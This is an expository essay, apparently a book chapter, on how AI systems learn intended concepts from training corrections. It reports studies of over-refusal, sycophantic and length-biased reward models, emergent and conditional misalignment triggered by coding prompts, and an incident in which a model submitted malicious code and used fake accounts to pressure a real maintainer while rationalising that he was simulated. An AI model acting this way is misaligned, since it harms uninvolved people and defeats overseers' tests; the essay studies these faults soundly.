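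Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, traced over-refusal to harmless details in harmful training requests. A model trained to refuse a request for help with breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents may learn to associate refusal with the filing cabinet as well as the theft. To test this, they used an altered version of Llama 3 that had almost no tendency to refuse, and trained it only on refusals of harmful requests. Its refusal rate on harmless counterparts of those requests, such as one about getting documents from the cabinet legally, rose from 3.6 to 100 per cent. After this training, it also refused 96 per cent of looser variants that left out several of the original details.

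The obvious correction is to add harmless requests with helpful answers. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general examples from Alpaca, a public collection, with 248 they built from the harmless details in the harmful requests.

| Training | Refuses harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard | Refuses school maths problems | Complies with harmful requests in SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 17% | 0% | 86% |
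| Refusals and 22,000 general examples | 99.9% | 96% | 1% |
| Refusals and 248 matched examples | 59% | 1% | 8% |

The matched examples narrowed the model's refusals far more than a much larger number of general ones. This fits the theory of teaching, in which the most useful examples rule out the learner's most likely mistakes. But the model still refused far more harmless requests than before its safety training, and the matched examples led it to comply with more harmful requests than the general ones did. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by looking for stock phrases, a method that can misclassify some answers.

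Even well-matched examples don't always help. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) added 250 harmless requests that look harmful, taken from XSTest, to the safety training of three small models. Compliance with the harmless requests in OR-Bench rose from 34 to 53 per cent in one model, stayed at 59 per cent in another and fell from 72 to 69 per cent in the third. They then used the same 250 examples before the usual safety training, to train the models' internal representations to keep them apart from 500 harmful requests. Compliance rose to 71, 85 and 83 per cent.

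Lu and colleagues' explanation is that training a model to refuse one request raises its chance of refusing others in proportion to how similarly the model processes them. The model processes harmful requests and their lookalikes very similarly, so ordinary training shifts its chance of refusing both. The effect extended beyond lookalikes in one small model, whose probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10 per cent during training.

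This helps explain why reducing over-refusal so often makes a model too compliant. If a model ranks requests by how alarming they look, developers who move the point at which it starts to refuse will reduce one kind of error but increase the other. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a correlation of 0.89 across 32 models between how safe a model is and how often it refuses harmless requests. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) tried three ways of reducing the influence of alarming words without retraining the model. All three increased compliance with both safe and unsafe requests, though newer models lost less safety.

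A model that learns to distinguish harmful from harmless requests more accurately can become safer while refusing fewer harmless ones. In the smallest model that Lu and colleagues tested, separating the two kinds of request raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 72 to 81 per cent, while over-refusal also fell. In the two larger models, safety declined by one or two percentage points, a small loss compared with the drop in over-refusal. All three models lost a little accuracy on some tests of general knowledge. The content of refusals may matter too. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) reports that training on the reasons for refusing, without the refusal itself, reduced false refusals with little loss of safety.

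Training on harmless examples can also weaken a model's earlier safety training. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes seven chat models that developers had already trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training on Alpaca, a set of harmless examples, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, and compliance with harmful requests typically rose by 22 percentage points. Researchers could still tell from the models' internal activity which requests were harmful, so the models had kept some information about the distinction.

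Alpaca therefore failed in opposite ways in the two experiments. Mixing it with refusals left the model refusing almost everything that looked alarming, while adding it afterwards made models help with things they should have refused. Neither result is surprising if ordinary requests for recipes and summaries give a model little information about the boundary between harmless and harmful requests.

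People also disagree about whether an AI system should refuse some requests. *Blind Refusal* examines requests for help getting around rules that are unjust, absurd or illegitimate. These requests involve breaking a rule, so tests made up of plainly safe requests don't cover them. Developers would have to decide when a rule deserves to be enforced before choosing the right counterexamples.

### Long answers and flattering ones

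Reward models learn proxies for quality as well as for harm. People choose longer answers more often than shorter ones, partly because longer answers often contain more of what they need. A reward model can therefore reward length itself and still match most of their choices. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that researchers have found this bias in reward models since the first uses of preference learning in language models.

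Removing the effect of length from a reward model's scores can make them match people's preferences less often. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study by Bu and colleagues, who found this with two such corrections, although both weakened the link between length and score. On prompts for which people preferred the longer answer, the failure rate more than doubled. The reward models favoured length less but had not learned when a question needs a long answer.

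Flattery is a more worrying proxy because it can lead a reward model to favour false answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions for which they already scored the right answer highest. The researchers added a user's suggestion to each question and checked whether the scores shifted towards it. All five models showed a statistically significant bias towards agreeing with the user, although the four newer ones did much better than the oldest. A reward model may therefore score the right answer highest when there is no suggestion, but score it below a wrong answer that the user suggests.

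*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) compared the reward model scores of answers that agreed with a user's misconception and answers that corrected it. For a significant share of prompts, agreement scored higher on average. Training on such scores can make an occasional fault common, because it favours whatever the reward model overrates.

Developers can correct one of these proxies and find that another takes its place. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes how this happens when a reward model relies on several features that tend to accompany good answers. Suppose it adds up points for accuracy, length and confidence, and a chatbot can give one of three answers:

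- A long answer gets 1 point for accuracy and 4 for length, making 5.
- A confident answer gets 1 point for accuracy and 3 for confidence, making 4.
- A careful answer gets 3 points for accuracy and nothing else.

The chatbot learns to give the long answer. If developers stop the reward model from giving points for length, the long answer drops to 1 point and the confident one scores highest, although it is no more accurate. The developers would see shorter answers and might conclude they had solved the problem. *Reward Bias Substitution* identifies flattery and expressed confidence as the most likely replacements for length.

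### Contrasts that confine a fault

Counterexamples can also teach a system a boundary that nobody wants. Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, trained small open models on data that contained an unwanted trait. Most of the traits were harmless, such as a preference for owls or a nineteenth-century persona. In some cases this data had little effect alone, but adding clean, contrasting data produced a hidden behaviour that appeared only under a particular condition. Clarke and colleagues warn that this can happen without anybody planning it.

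Clean data may narrow a fault instead of removing it, because contrasting examples also show a learner where a behaviour stops. The learner may then keep the behaviour in the remaining cases. Corrections could have the same effect if they all share some feature, such as being maths problems or resembling a safety test. The system would then behave well wherever that feature was present, including in every case its developers had checked.

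## Whether the system already has the intended concept

Before anyone corrects a language model, it has processed a lot of human writing about harm, honesty and kindness, and it may already have formed these concepts. If so, a few corrections can show which of its existing concepts the trainers mean, so they don't have to teach it "harmful" from scratch. This *selection argument* is the most serious reply to premise 3, the claim that nothing in the learner reliably favours the intended concept.

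A system that already has the intended concept could need much less feedback to identify it. Suppose a system has 1,000 concepts, including the intended one. Ten well-chosen yes/no answers could then be enough to pick it out. Now suppose the system has no ready concepts and represents each request only by 20 yes/no features, such as whether it mentions a weapon. A learner with no bias would need a separate answer for each of the 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations of features, since any combination might be harmful whatever the others are. If it considered only concepts that require, forbid or ignore each feature, it would have 3²⁰ candidates, about 3.5 billion, and could manage with as few as 32 answers. But the concept of harm is unlikely to be that simple.

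If a system has already learned the candidate concepts from text, that text supplies most of the information needed to identify the intended one, and corrections supply the rest. Ten yes-or-no answers from trainers can pick out one concept from about a thousand, but only if the intended concept is among them and each question divides the remaining candidates about evenly. The system doesn't have to prefer the intended concept from the start, as long as there are few enough rivals for trainers to rule out.

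### Bad examples that change a model's character

If training selects among concepts the system already has, a narrow lesson should sometimes change behaviour on unrelated subjects. Jan Betley and colleagues found such a case in 2025 when they trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming answers containing security flaws that the user had not asked for. The model then sometimes praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. Nadaf (2026) reports in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that it affected 20 per cent of answers to eight selected questions and 6 per cent of answers to a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training data asked for the same flawed code for a security course.

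The code was nearly identical in both cases, so the difference probably came from what the code implied about its author. A model that learns to predict human text learns to write like many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Someone who secretly puts flaws in other people's programs is probably malicious, so training on such programs may make the model write like a malicious person on every subject.

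In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for representations of characters inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. The feature with the strongest effect was most active on text by morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original model give malicious answers, and suppressing it in misaligned models made such answers rarer. The researchers also caused emergent misalignment in another model by rewarding bad advice with only a score. Because a score carries far less information than a written example, they suggest that the training may have drawn on something the model already represented.

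Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before training on bad examples. He had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model process the same answers twice, once as the words of a reckless speaker and once as those of a careful one, and recorded how its internal activity differed. Removing this difference throughout later training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent, while random changes of the same size had no such effect. However, the removal also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the reduction may not have come only from preventing that behaviour from generalising.

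*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) found emergent misalignment consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. Larger models were more susceptible, and the misalignment appeared late, when the model had almost finished learning the narrow task, so stopping training earlier could often prevent it. The form of the training data also matters. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) could not reliably cause emergent misalignment with documents written by people, but succeeded with questions and answers they generated from the same content.

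Not everyone accepts that models select a character. The broad change might instead be a by-product of training, if the adjustments that teach the narrow task also affect other behaviour. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models can learn the narrow task without the broad change, but that the general solution is more stable and efficient. That would explain why training tends to find the general solution, but it doesn't show that the model already had it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause as an open question.

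### How few examples reverse it

For people who want to correct AI systems, reversing misalignment matters more than producing it. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned and trained it on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, only 0.1 per cent of its answers were misaligned. (The paper puts the number of examples at 120 in one place and 200 in another.) Training it instead on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with programming, reduced the figure to 0.5 per cent in the same number of steps. So few examples on another subject could hardly have taught the model to behave well from scratch.

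However, correcting the model's general character did not fully correct the habit of writing insecure code that had first changed it. The model trained on health advice wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code, and a wider set of tests still found some misbehaviour after 180 steps.

Two later studies cast more doubt on the recovery. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and it stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and they could misalign the model again.

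Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Even after all 10,000, models could pass the usual tests and still give malicious answers to prompts that resembled programming tasks. In a related experiment, the researchers mixed the two kinds of data. When a fifth of the mixture was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of ordinary questions, but to 22 per cent when the prompt also told it to write its answer as Python code.

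The evidence that narrow training can bring out a character the model already has is therefore stronger than the evidence that a few clean examples can reliably restore its previous character. A test that resembles ordinary conversation may show only which character the model adopts in that setting.

### Which categories take a name easily

Experiments on word learning test more directly whether a learner picks up existing categories faster than new ones. *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026) used an image-recognition model that turns each photograph into a list of numbers, with similar lists for photographs it treats as alike. Vera kept this model fixed and added simple learners to attach words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", to its categories. Each learner saw five examples of each of three words and then named new photographs. Some words covered one category, such as frogs,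 while others covered two.

| What each word covered | New photographs named correctly |
|---|---|
| One category | 94% |
| Two similar categories | 85% |
| Two moderately different categories | 65% |
| Two very different categories | 53% |
| (Guessing) | 33% |

A word for two categories still had only five examples, which may explain part of the drop from 94 to 85 per cent. It can't explain the further drop to 53 per cent, because all the combined categories had the same limit.

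"Similar" here means similar as measured by the image model, which may not match what people consider related. To separate the two, Vera ran a second experiment with 100 pairs of categories and used a dictionary-like database to measure how closely each pair was related in meaning. The learners named pairs that looked alike correctly about 88 per cent of the time, and pairs that looked different about 82 per cent of the time. Relatedness in meaning made no detectable difference in either group.

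These results support the selection argument only for concepts that the learner's representation already groups together. The image model missed relations in meaning that people find obvious, much as a toddler's attention to shape leads her to call a round money box "ball". A language model represents much more than appearance or vocabulary, so it may well group harmful requests together, but an experiment with photographs can't show whether it does. Vera's learners also could not change the representation they were given, whereas training normally changes a language model's representation.

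### Neighbours of the intended concept

A system that has a concept of harm probably also has concepts of what is illegal, what most people would call harmful and what would embarrass a company. A few corrections might lead the system to use one of these instead, unless trainers find cases where only some of these concepts apply.

People can find cases that separate the intended concept from a neighbouring one when they know what the neighbouring concept is. To separate "harmful" from "illegal", they can ask about a cruel but lawful message to a grieving colleague, or about crossing an empty road against the lights. People have written at length about how these concepts differ, which makes such cases easier to find.

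This method fails when two similar concepts, such as not misleading people and not getting caught, differ only in cases people don't notice. A preference for simpler concepts wouldn't clearly favour honesty, because both concepts require the system to keep track of what the other person believes. The system might even learn to avoid getting caught before it learns honesty, because people get annoyed as a direct result of catching a lie. Already having the concept of honesty therefore doesn't guarantee that a system will select it, though the system can't select it without having it.

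### Recognising harm and avoiding it

A system may also have the right concept but apply it only when asked. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a computer with internet access. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the exercise, into accepting it. During the task, the model stated that the people it was targeting were simulated.

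Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation to find out whether this mistake explained the attack:

1. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relies on during a long task, at the point just before it submitted the malicious code.
2. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.
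3. In some runs they let the model continue with its task. In others they asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits of the exercise.

With about four additions, the model described an attack as harmful and outside the exercise in most of its answers to direct questions. But when it continued with the task, the additions did not change how often it attacked, and it attacked in every run even with all 16.

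Something similar happened when children in Rescorla's study picked out a strawberry when asked and called it "apple" minutes later, but those children may have just failed to recall the word. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated.

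A defender of the selection argument could reply that the model had the right concept of harm but the wrong facts. That fits the original incident better than the replay, because in the replay the model could give the right answer when asked. Another reply is that further training can connect judgement to action. Instructions could still affect the model's behaviour, since it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs when the researchers added a section telling it not to. In 100 new simulated scenarios, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider 60 per cent of the time, while later Anthropic models did so at most 1 per cent of the time. But the later models also suspected much more often that their alignment was being tested, so the improvement may partly reflect better recognition of tests.

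The replay covers only hacking exercises, and the researchers had to rely partly on the models' own written reasoning. Still, six of the seven models they compared often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, they answered that attacking would harm real people. Correcting a model's answers about harm may therefore do little to improve its behaviour in long tasks, where few people have checked that behaviour. This strengthens the case for premise 2, that untested cases differ systematically from tested ones, even if premise 3 is wrong about what the model knows.

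### When people and machines have different concepts

Selection also goes wrong if the system's concepts divide the world differently from people's. In the simulation by Rane and colleagues, for example, a learner misjudged what a walker wanted because it assumed that the walker knew about the gaps in the walls. The researchers also give a formal limit on how much this kind of mistake can cost. A machine that ignores the difference in concepts can do worse than one that allows for it by at most

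γ × *R* × *D* / (1 − γ)²

*R* is the largest possible reward for one step, and *D* measures how far the person's beliefs about the results of an action can differ from the facts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much each step counts compared with the one before. Suppose *R* is 1 and *D* is 0.02, which means that the person assigns at most 1 per cent of the probability to the wrong results. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 1.8 points, while the best and worst possible plans differ by at most 20. If γ is 0.99, so that distant steps matter more, the limit is 198 points out of a possible 200, which guarantees almost nothing. The formula describes the worst case, and typical losses may be much smaller.

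A machine can reduce the problem by estimating people's concepts along with their preferences, as people seem to do. When Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants similar routes through a maze, the participants' conclusions resembled those of a model that accounted for what the walker had understood. But that model allowed for only two possibilities, that the walker knew about the gaps in the walls or did not, and nobody can list all the ways a person's concept of fairness might differ from a machine's.

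A more optimistic reply is that capable learners will arrive at many of the same concepts without help, because some concepts summarise the world so efficiently that almost any good learner will find them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the *natural abstraction hypothesis*. "Tree" is a plausible example, because a learner that knows something is a tree can predict a lot about its shape, growth and behaviour in the wind. Harm and fairness are less certain examples, since they depend on what people care about as well as on how the world works. Language models have an advantage here because they learn from what people write about both. Yet the reward models based on Gemma and Llama favoured different values after training on the same comparisons, so learning from human text does not ensure that two systems will give the same concepts the same weight.

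### Cases that nobody has settled

Even a system with exactly the concepts people have today will meet cases that those concepts don't settle. Suppose a widow asks an assistant to speak to her every evening as her dead husband. Agreeing would be helpful in one sense, because it comforts her, but unhelpful in another, because it may keep her from accepting his death. Later technology will produce stranger cases and may change which concepts are useful for describing the world.

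Some alignment researchers see a dilemma for future systems that keep learning from rewards after release. If rewards continue to shape a system's goals, those goals will fit the rewards more and more closely, including their mistakes. A system rewarded for human approval might learn to pressure people into approving. If developers stop rewards from shaping the goals once they seem right, the system will still learn about the world, and its concepts will change as it connects them with new facts. Its concept of "helpful" might then drift away from anything people would recognise.

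People also extend their concepts to new cases, but they can consult the feelings of sympathy or unease that helped shape those concepts. When people consider whether a strange future would count as "human flourishing", they largely check whether they approve of it, which may make the concept seem better defined than it is. A system without such reactions has only the associations it learned.

Current language models often handle unfamiliar moral questions well, which suggests that those associations are enough for many new cases. But human writing already contains many reactions to imaginary futures, so these questions may be less new than they look. Human feelings are also an imperfect guide. For much of history, many people were untroubled by slavery, and the arguments that helped to change their minds are in the text that models learn from. Developers could also let rewards shape a system's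 aims in some situations but not others. Compassion may work a little like this, if people learn it mainly in the company of others and keep it when they are alone. Nobody has yet turned that idea into a reliable training method.

### Grue and the rule for addition

Nelson Goodman's "grue" puzzle, from the 1950s, shows how far the problem of finite evidence extends. Goodman defined a thing as grue if it is examined before some future date and found to be green, or if it is not examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two disagree about emeralds first examined after that date. The date in the definition of "grue" is no reason to prefer "green", because someone who had grown up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green".

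In 1982 Saul Kripke, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein, raised the same doubt about what a person already means. Suppose someone who has never added a number as large as 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she always meant "quus", which gives the same result as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Her past answers fit both rules. Any instruction she remembers, such as "count the two piles together", contains words that the sceptic can reinterpret in the same way. Her inclination to say 125 doesn't show that she meant addition either, because people are also inclined to make mistakes.

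These puzzles show that no finite set of examples or corrections can single out a concept by itself, but not that any learner will choose "grue" or "quus". Children learn addition from a few hundred sums because they are inclined to continue in the same way as their teachers. If an AI system shares enough of these inclinations, a few corrections can be enough in practice, and researchers can test whether it shares them by giving it new cases.

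Shared inclinations explain why people agree that 68 + 57 is 125, but they don't answer the sceptic, because they don't explain what makes that answer correct. A community could also share an inclination to make a mistake. Vera's artificial learners came to use most words alike mainly because they shared an image model, and they would have shared its errors too. Similarly, a system that applied every human concept to new cases exactly as people do would inherit their common mistakes about harm.

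## Corrections that give reasons, contrasts or the right answer

Some kinds of correction rule out far more wrong concepts than others. Suppose an AI assistant for office email sends a file as soon as its user asks. The file lists salaries, the recipient works outside the company, and the user has marked the message urgent. The user wanted the assistant to ask for confirmation first, as it should with any file that lists salaries.

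Suppose the assistant can consider 29 rules. One is to send every file immediately. Each of the others has a condition and an action to take when it holds: ask first, encrypt the file, delay it or refuse. Otherwise, the assistant sends the file. The condition requires one, two or all three of the features (salaries, outside recipient, urgency), which makes seven conditions and 28 rules. The table shows how many rules remain after each of the user's five corrections.

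| Kind of correction | What the user says | Rules left |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "You shouldn't have sent that." | 28 |
| Comparison | "Asking me first would have been better than refusing." | 21 |
| Right answer | "You should have asked me first." | 7 |
| Minimal contrast | "Without the salaries, you could have sent the same urgent message to the same person." | 4 |
| Feature that matters | "Always ask first if a file lists salaries, whatever else is true." | 1 |

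"Wrong" rules out only the rule of sending everything. The right answer tells the assistant what to do with this file but leaves all seven conditions possible, so it might now ask before sending anything urgent, even a lunch menu. The contrast shows that the condition includes salaries, though it may also include the outside recipient, the urgency or both. Two more contrasts, one without the outside recipient and one without the urgency, would identify the condition. For rules of this kind, 20 features allow more than a million conditions, but 20 contrasts are enough to find the right one, and a clear statement of the condition can replace them all.

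The order depends on what the assistant already knows. If the assistant already knew that only salaries could matter, the right answer would be enough. If it couldn't recognise a list of salaries, the user's last statement would be no help.

### Words against scores

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, work out how much a learner can gain from feedback in words. In one of their examples, a learner must find a hidden solution with *L* steps and *S* options for each step. It proposes a complete solution, gets feedback and tries again. The last column of the table shows the most times a careful learner could fail with five steps and 10 options for each.

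| Feedback after a failed attempt | How the difficulty grows | Most failures |
|---|---|---|
| Only that something is wrong | *S* to the power *L* | 99,999 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | *S* × *L* | 45 |
| The right version of that step | *L* | 5 |
| All the right steps | Stays constant | 1 |

A learner that knows where its first mistake is can solve one step at a time, so it fails at most nine times per step instead of trying every combination.

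Xu and colleagues measure difficulty by the *transfer eluder dimension*. This is the length of the longest list of attempts in which, for each attempt, some two hypotheses fit the feedback on everything earlier in the list but predict clearly different rewards for that attempt. They prove that if feedback lets the learner tell apart any hypotheses that predict different rewards, learning from it is no harder by this measure than learning from the rewards themselves. But easy problems can also have a high dimension. If the feedback names the best action and reveals nothing else about the rewards, the dimension can be infinite even though the learner needs only one try.

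The proofs assume that the learner's hypotheses include the true one, that the learner can tell when feedback contradicts a hypothesis, and that the feedback isn't systematically misleading. Complete solutions do best in this example because there is only one problem to solve. A user who says "You should have asked me first" has given the complete solution for one file, but the assistant still has to work out which other files to ask about.

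Appelgren and Lascarides (2023), in *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections*, tested explanations on a simulated agent that did have to learn general rules. The task was a simplified version of cleaning a table, where one should wipe up almonds gently and marker pen firmly. The agent saw 100 coloured shapes one at a time and chose the speed, energy and direction of a movement for each. Rules hidden from the agent required, for example, gentle movements for red squares. The agent started with no concept of red and had to learn how little energy counted as gentle.

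| What the teacher said after a mistake | Agent that used the whole correction | Agent that used only "yes" and "no" | Agent that moved at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole rule every time | 5 mistakes | 10 | 16 |
| Only the right manner for half the rules | 11 mistakes | 16 | 31 |

These figures are averages over five trials, and results varied a good deal between trials. The comparison also favours explanations, because Appelgren and Lascarides built the "yes" and "no" agent to treat each colour it saw as a separate case, without grouping similar shades. An agent that could generalize from "yes" and "no" might have closed part of the gap.

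A partial correction such as "no, do it quickly" leaves the agent to work out why. If it has just seen a red square, the rule might concern red things, squares or only red squares. The agent kept a tally for and against each possibility, and the teacher's approval helped it decide. For instance, a "yes" to a slow movement on a red circle counted against the idea that red things need quick movements. Agents that ignored approval made about two more mistakes in both experiments. Corrections mostly gave the agent examples of movements that were not gentle, so it also needed some approved movements to learn what a gentle movement was.

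### Supplying the right answer

A teacher who supplies right answers also changes which examples the learner sees. Angluin and Becerra-Bonache (2011), in *Effects of Meaning-Preserving Corrections on Language Learning*, simulated a learner that described pairs of shapes in limited versions of ten languages. One teacher corrected the form of the learner's faulty descriptions, while another ignored them and gave a random valid description. With the correcting teacher, the learner needed 2,600 exchanges instead of 3,400 to reach 99 per cent performance in Greek, and 2,900 instead of 3,700 in Russian. Correction brought no clear gain in the other eight languages.

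In those eight, the learner spent most of the later exchanges waiting to hear every sentence pattern, and a correction usually repeated the pattern the learner had just used. When Angluin and Becerra-Bonache reduced the number of patterns from 68 to 8, corrections cut the number of exchanges by 12 to 38 per cent in every language. The learner treated corrections like any other sentence, so the gain came entirely from hearing more examples of what it was getting wrong. A later article on the model, *A model of language learning with semantics and meaning-preserving corrections*, also reports that corrections can speed up learning under certain conditions.

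Castro-Garcia and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *Modeling Language Learning in Corrective Feedback Interactions*, trained a small neural network on the English version of this task. When the teacher gave a random valid description only after errors, the network reached 90 per cent accuracy in 2,500 to 3,000 exchanges. It took 11,500 to 12,000 when the teacher replied every time, perhaps because the replies led it to abandon descriptions that were already right. But the network learned the widest range of descriptions, 55 per cent of the valid ones, when it always got a reply.

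When the network made an error, the teacher replied with the valid description closest to the network's own. The network reached 90 per cent accuracy within 500 exchanges, largely by naming the shape of only one object, which was accurate but uninformative. A system can therefore make fewer mistakes after correction because it gives only easy answers.

Corrections have had mixed results with small language models. In 2025 the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on no more text than a child might encounter, let some entrants use a larger model as a teacher. In the organisers' own example, described in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025), a small model continued a passage and the teacher rewrote the continuation to improve its grammar, coherence and relevance. The small model then trained on the rewritten version and learned to prefer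 it to its own. Entries that learned with a teacher generally scored lower than those that learned from text alone. *Dialogue Is Not Enough to Make a Communicative BabyLM* (2025) reports that a model trained on dialogue did worse than the organisers' corrected model on almost every task, but the corrected model had also trained on the full collection of text.

The winning entry with a teacher used only scores. *Once Upon a Time* (Mayer Martins, Bashir and colleagues, 2025) had a small model write stories, which the teacher rated for readability, coherence and creativity. A model first trained on 90 million words scored higher after this feedback than one trained on 500 million words without it. Scores can therefore work well, but they weren't sparse here, since the teacher rated more than 331,000 stories. The reward also included a bonus for length. A model first trained on only 20 million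 words learned to write longer stories, but the teacher still gave them almost no points for quality. With so little prior training, it could learn only the simplest part of the reward.

### Cases on either side of the line

People often use contrasts when they teach by example. Ouyang and Frank (2017), in *Pedagogical learning*, asked 39 adults to teach four rules about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", by writing examples that did or didn't fit. Their negative examples tended to fall just outside the rule, and many were small edits of a positive one, such as "1234" after "12345". On average, a person's examples fell into 3.27 groups of similar strings, fewer than the five or so expected by chance.

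Other people could often work out the rules from a handful of these examples, but some who saw examples of the five-digit rule thought that the digits had to increase. Contrasting "12345" with "1234" shows that the number of digits matters, but it doesn't rule out that misunderstanding, because the digits increase in both. A contrast tests only the features that differ between the two cases, so the teacher has to anticipate what the learner might misunderstand.

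A learner can get more from such examples if it assumes that the teacher chose them to be helpful. Ouyang and Frank built a learner that modelled which examples a helpful teacher would give for each rule. In one of their settings, this raised its accuracy from 0.25 to 0.8, though it had only three candidate rules to choose from each time. The same assumption could make a teacher's mistakes do more harm, and people had mislabelled 6.6 per cent of the examples.

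Software can also look for useful contrasts. Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories*, built a system called Mocha for people who want to sort text into their own categories:

1. The user labels a few sentences, and Mocha learns simple word patterns from them.
2. A language model rewrites some of these sentences so that they still match a pattern but seem to belong to another category.
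3. The user accepts or rejects the language model's label for each new sentence.
4. Mocha learns the patterns again from all the labels.

One participant found that Mocha had learned to label sentences "fearful" if they mentioned a sister. The participant then labelled sentences that mentioned sisters but weren't fearful, and Mocha eventually replaced the pattern with ones based on words like "frighten". This is the same kind of correction as the constructed rescues in the "Humans" game, which separated saving people from moving the score bar.

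When Mocha trained on the contrasts as well, the share of its labels that were right rose from an average of 63 to 87 per cent across the 18 participants. The share of relevant sentences it found rose from 47 to 64 per cent. Its overall score improved for 16 participants and fell for two. But the models that had the contrasts also had more labels to train on, so the study doesn't show how much of the gain came from the contrasts themselves.

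### Understanding a reason

A learner has to interpret the reason it is given. Suppose the user only says, "You should have asked because the file lists salaries." The assistant could conclude that it should ask whenever a file lists salaries, or only when the file is in an urgent message to an outsider. It might also treat salaries as one example of personal information and ask about medical records too, which the user may well want but hasn't said.

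Appelgren and Lascarides show that a correction can help teach an agent what the words in it mean. Their agent treated every correction as true and relevant. From "no, when you see red squares do it gently", it inferred that the shape in front of it was red and that its last movement wasn't gentle. But they had built this reasoning into the agent, which also already linked "gently" to energy rather than speed. A system without this starting point may draw the wrong lesson from a good explanation.

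The same problem arises when a system infers the reason for itself. GIFT, a method from Amin and colleagues, uses a language model to infer the purpose behind a person's actions. In their example, a robot has seen someone pack a paintbrush. It should also pack modelling clay if the purpose is to pack art supplies, but not if the purpose is to set aside painting supplies. On the two harder tasks, packing a bag and filling a drawer, GIFT predicted which movements people preferred about 20 per cent better than the next best method. The same language model did worse when it matched objects without first stating a purpose, so GIFT's advantage did not come only from the model's general knowledge. But the purpose it infers can be too broad or too narrow, and GIFT acts on it without estimating how likely it is to be right.

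Models differ in how well they use feedback. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) describes experiments in which each model acted as both student and teacher, and the student had up to ten attempts at each problem. Improvement depended more on which model was the student than on which was the teacher. The students that solved the most problems on the first attempt didn't necessarily make the best use of feedback.

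Anthropic now relies more on reasons in training. In *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), it replaced a list of standalone principles for its Claude models with explanations of why they should act in certain ways, though it kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases. An explanation may help a model with a case that no rule mentions. For example, knowing that a rule is meant to protect people's privacy would help the office assistant handle medical records. To measure this effect, researchers would need to compare models whose training differed only in the explanations. *Refuse without Refusal* provides the nearest evidence. It reports fewer false refusals after training on reasons alone, but this result covers one behaviour and is weak evidence about the effect of a whole constitution.

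People may also give reasons that don't explain their own choices. A rater might say that she chose an answer for its accuracy when its length had swayed her. Developers can test this by shortening the answer without making it less accurate and seeing whether she still chooses it. Such tests can also change the person's mind. Some of Mocha's users relabelled their original sentences after seeing the contrasts. One had realised that a business such as a doctor's office sells a service as its product, so the sentence belonged in both categories. Contrasts can therefore help people decide what they mean, but a reason they gave earlier may no longer describe the concept they want.

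### Shared mistakes and unasked questions

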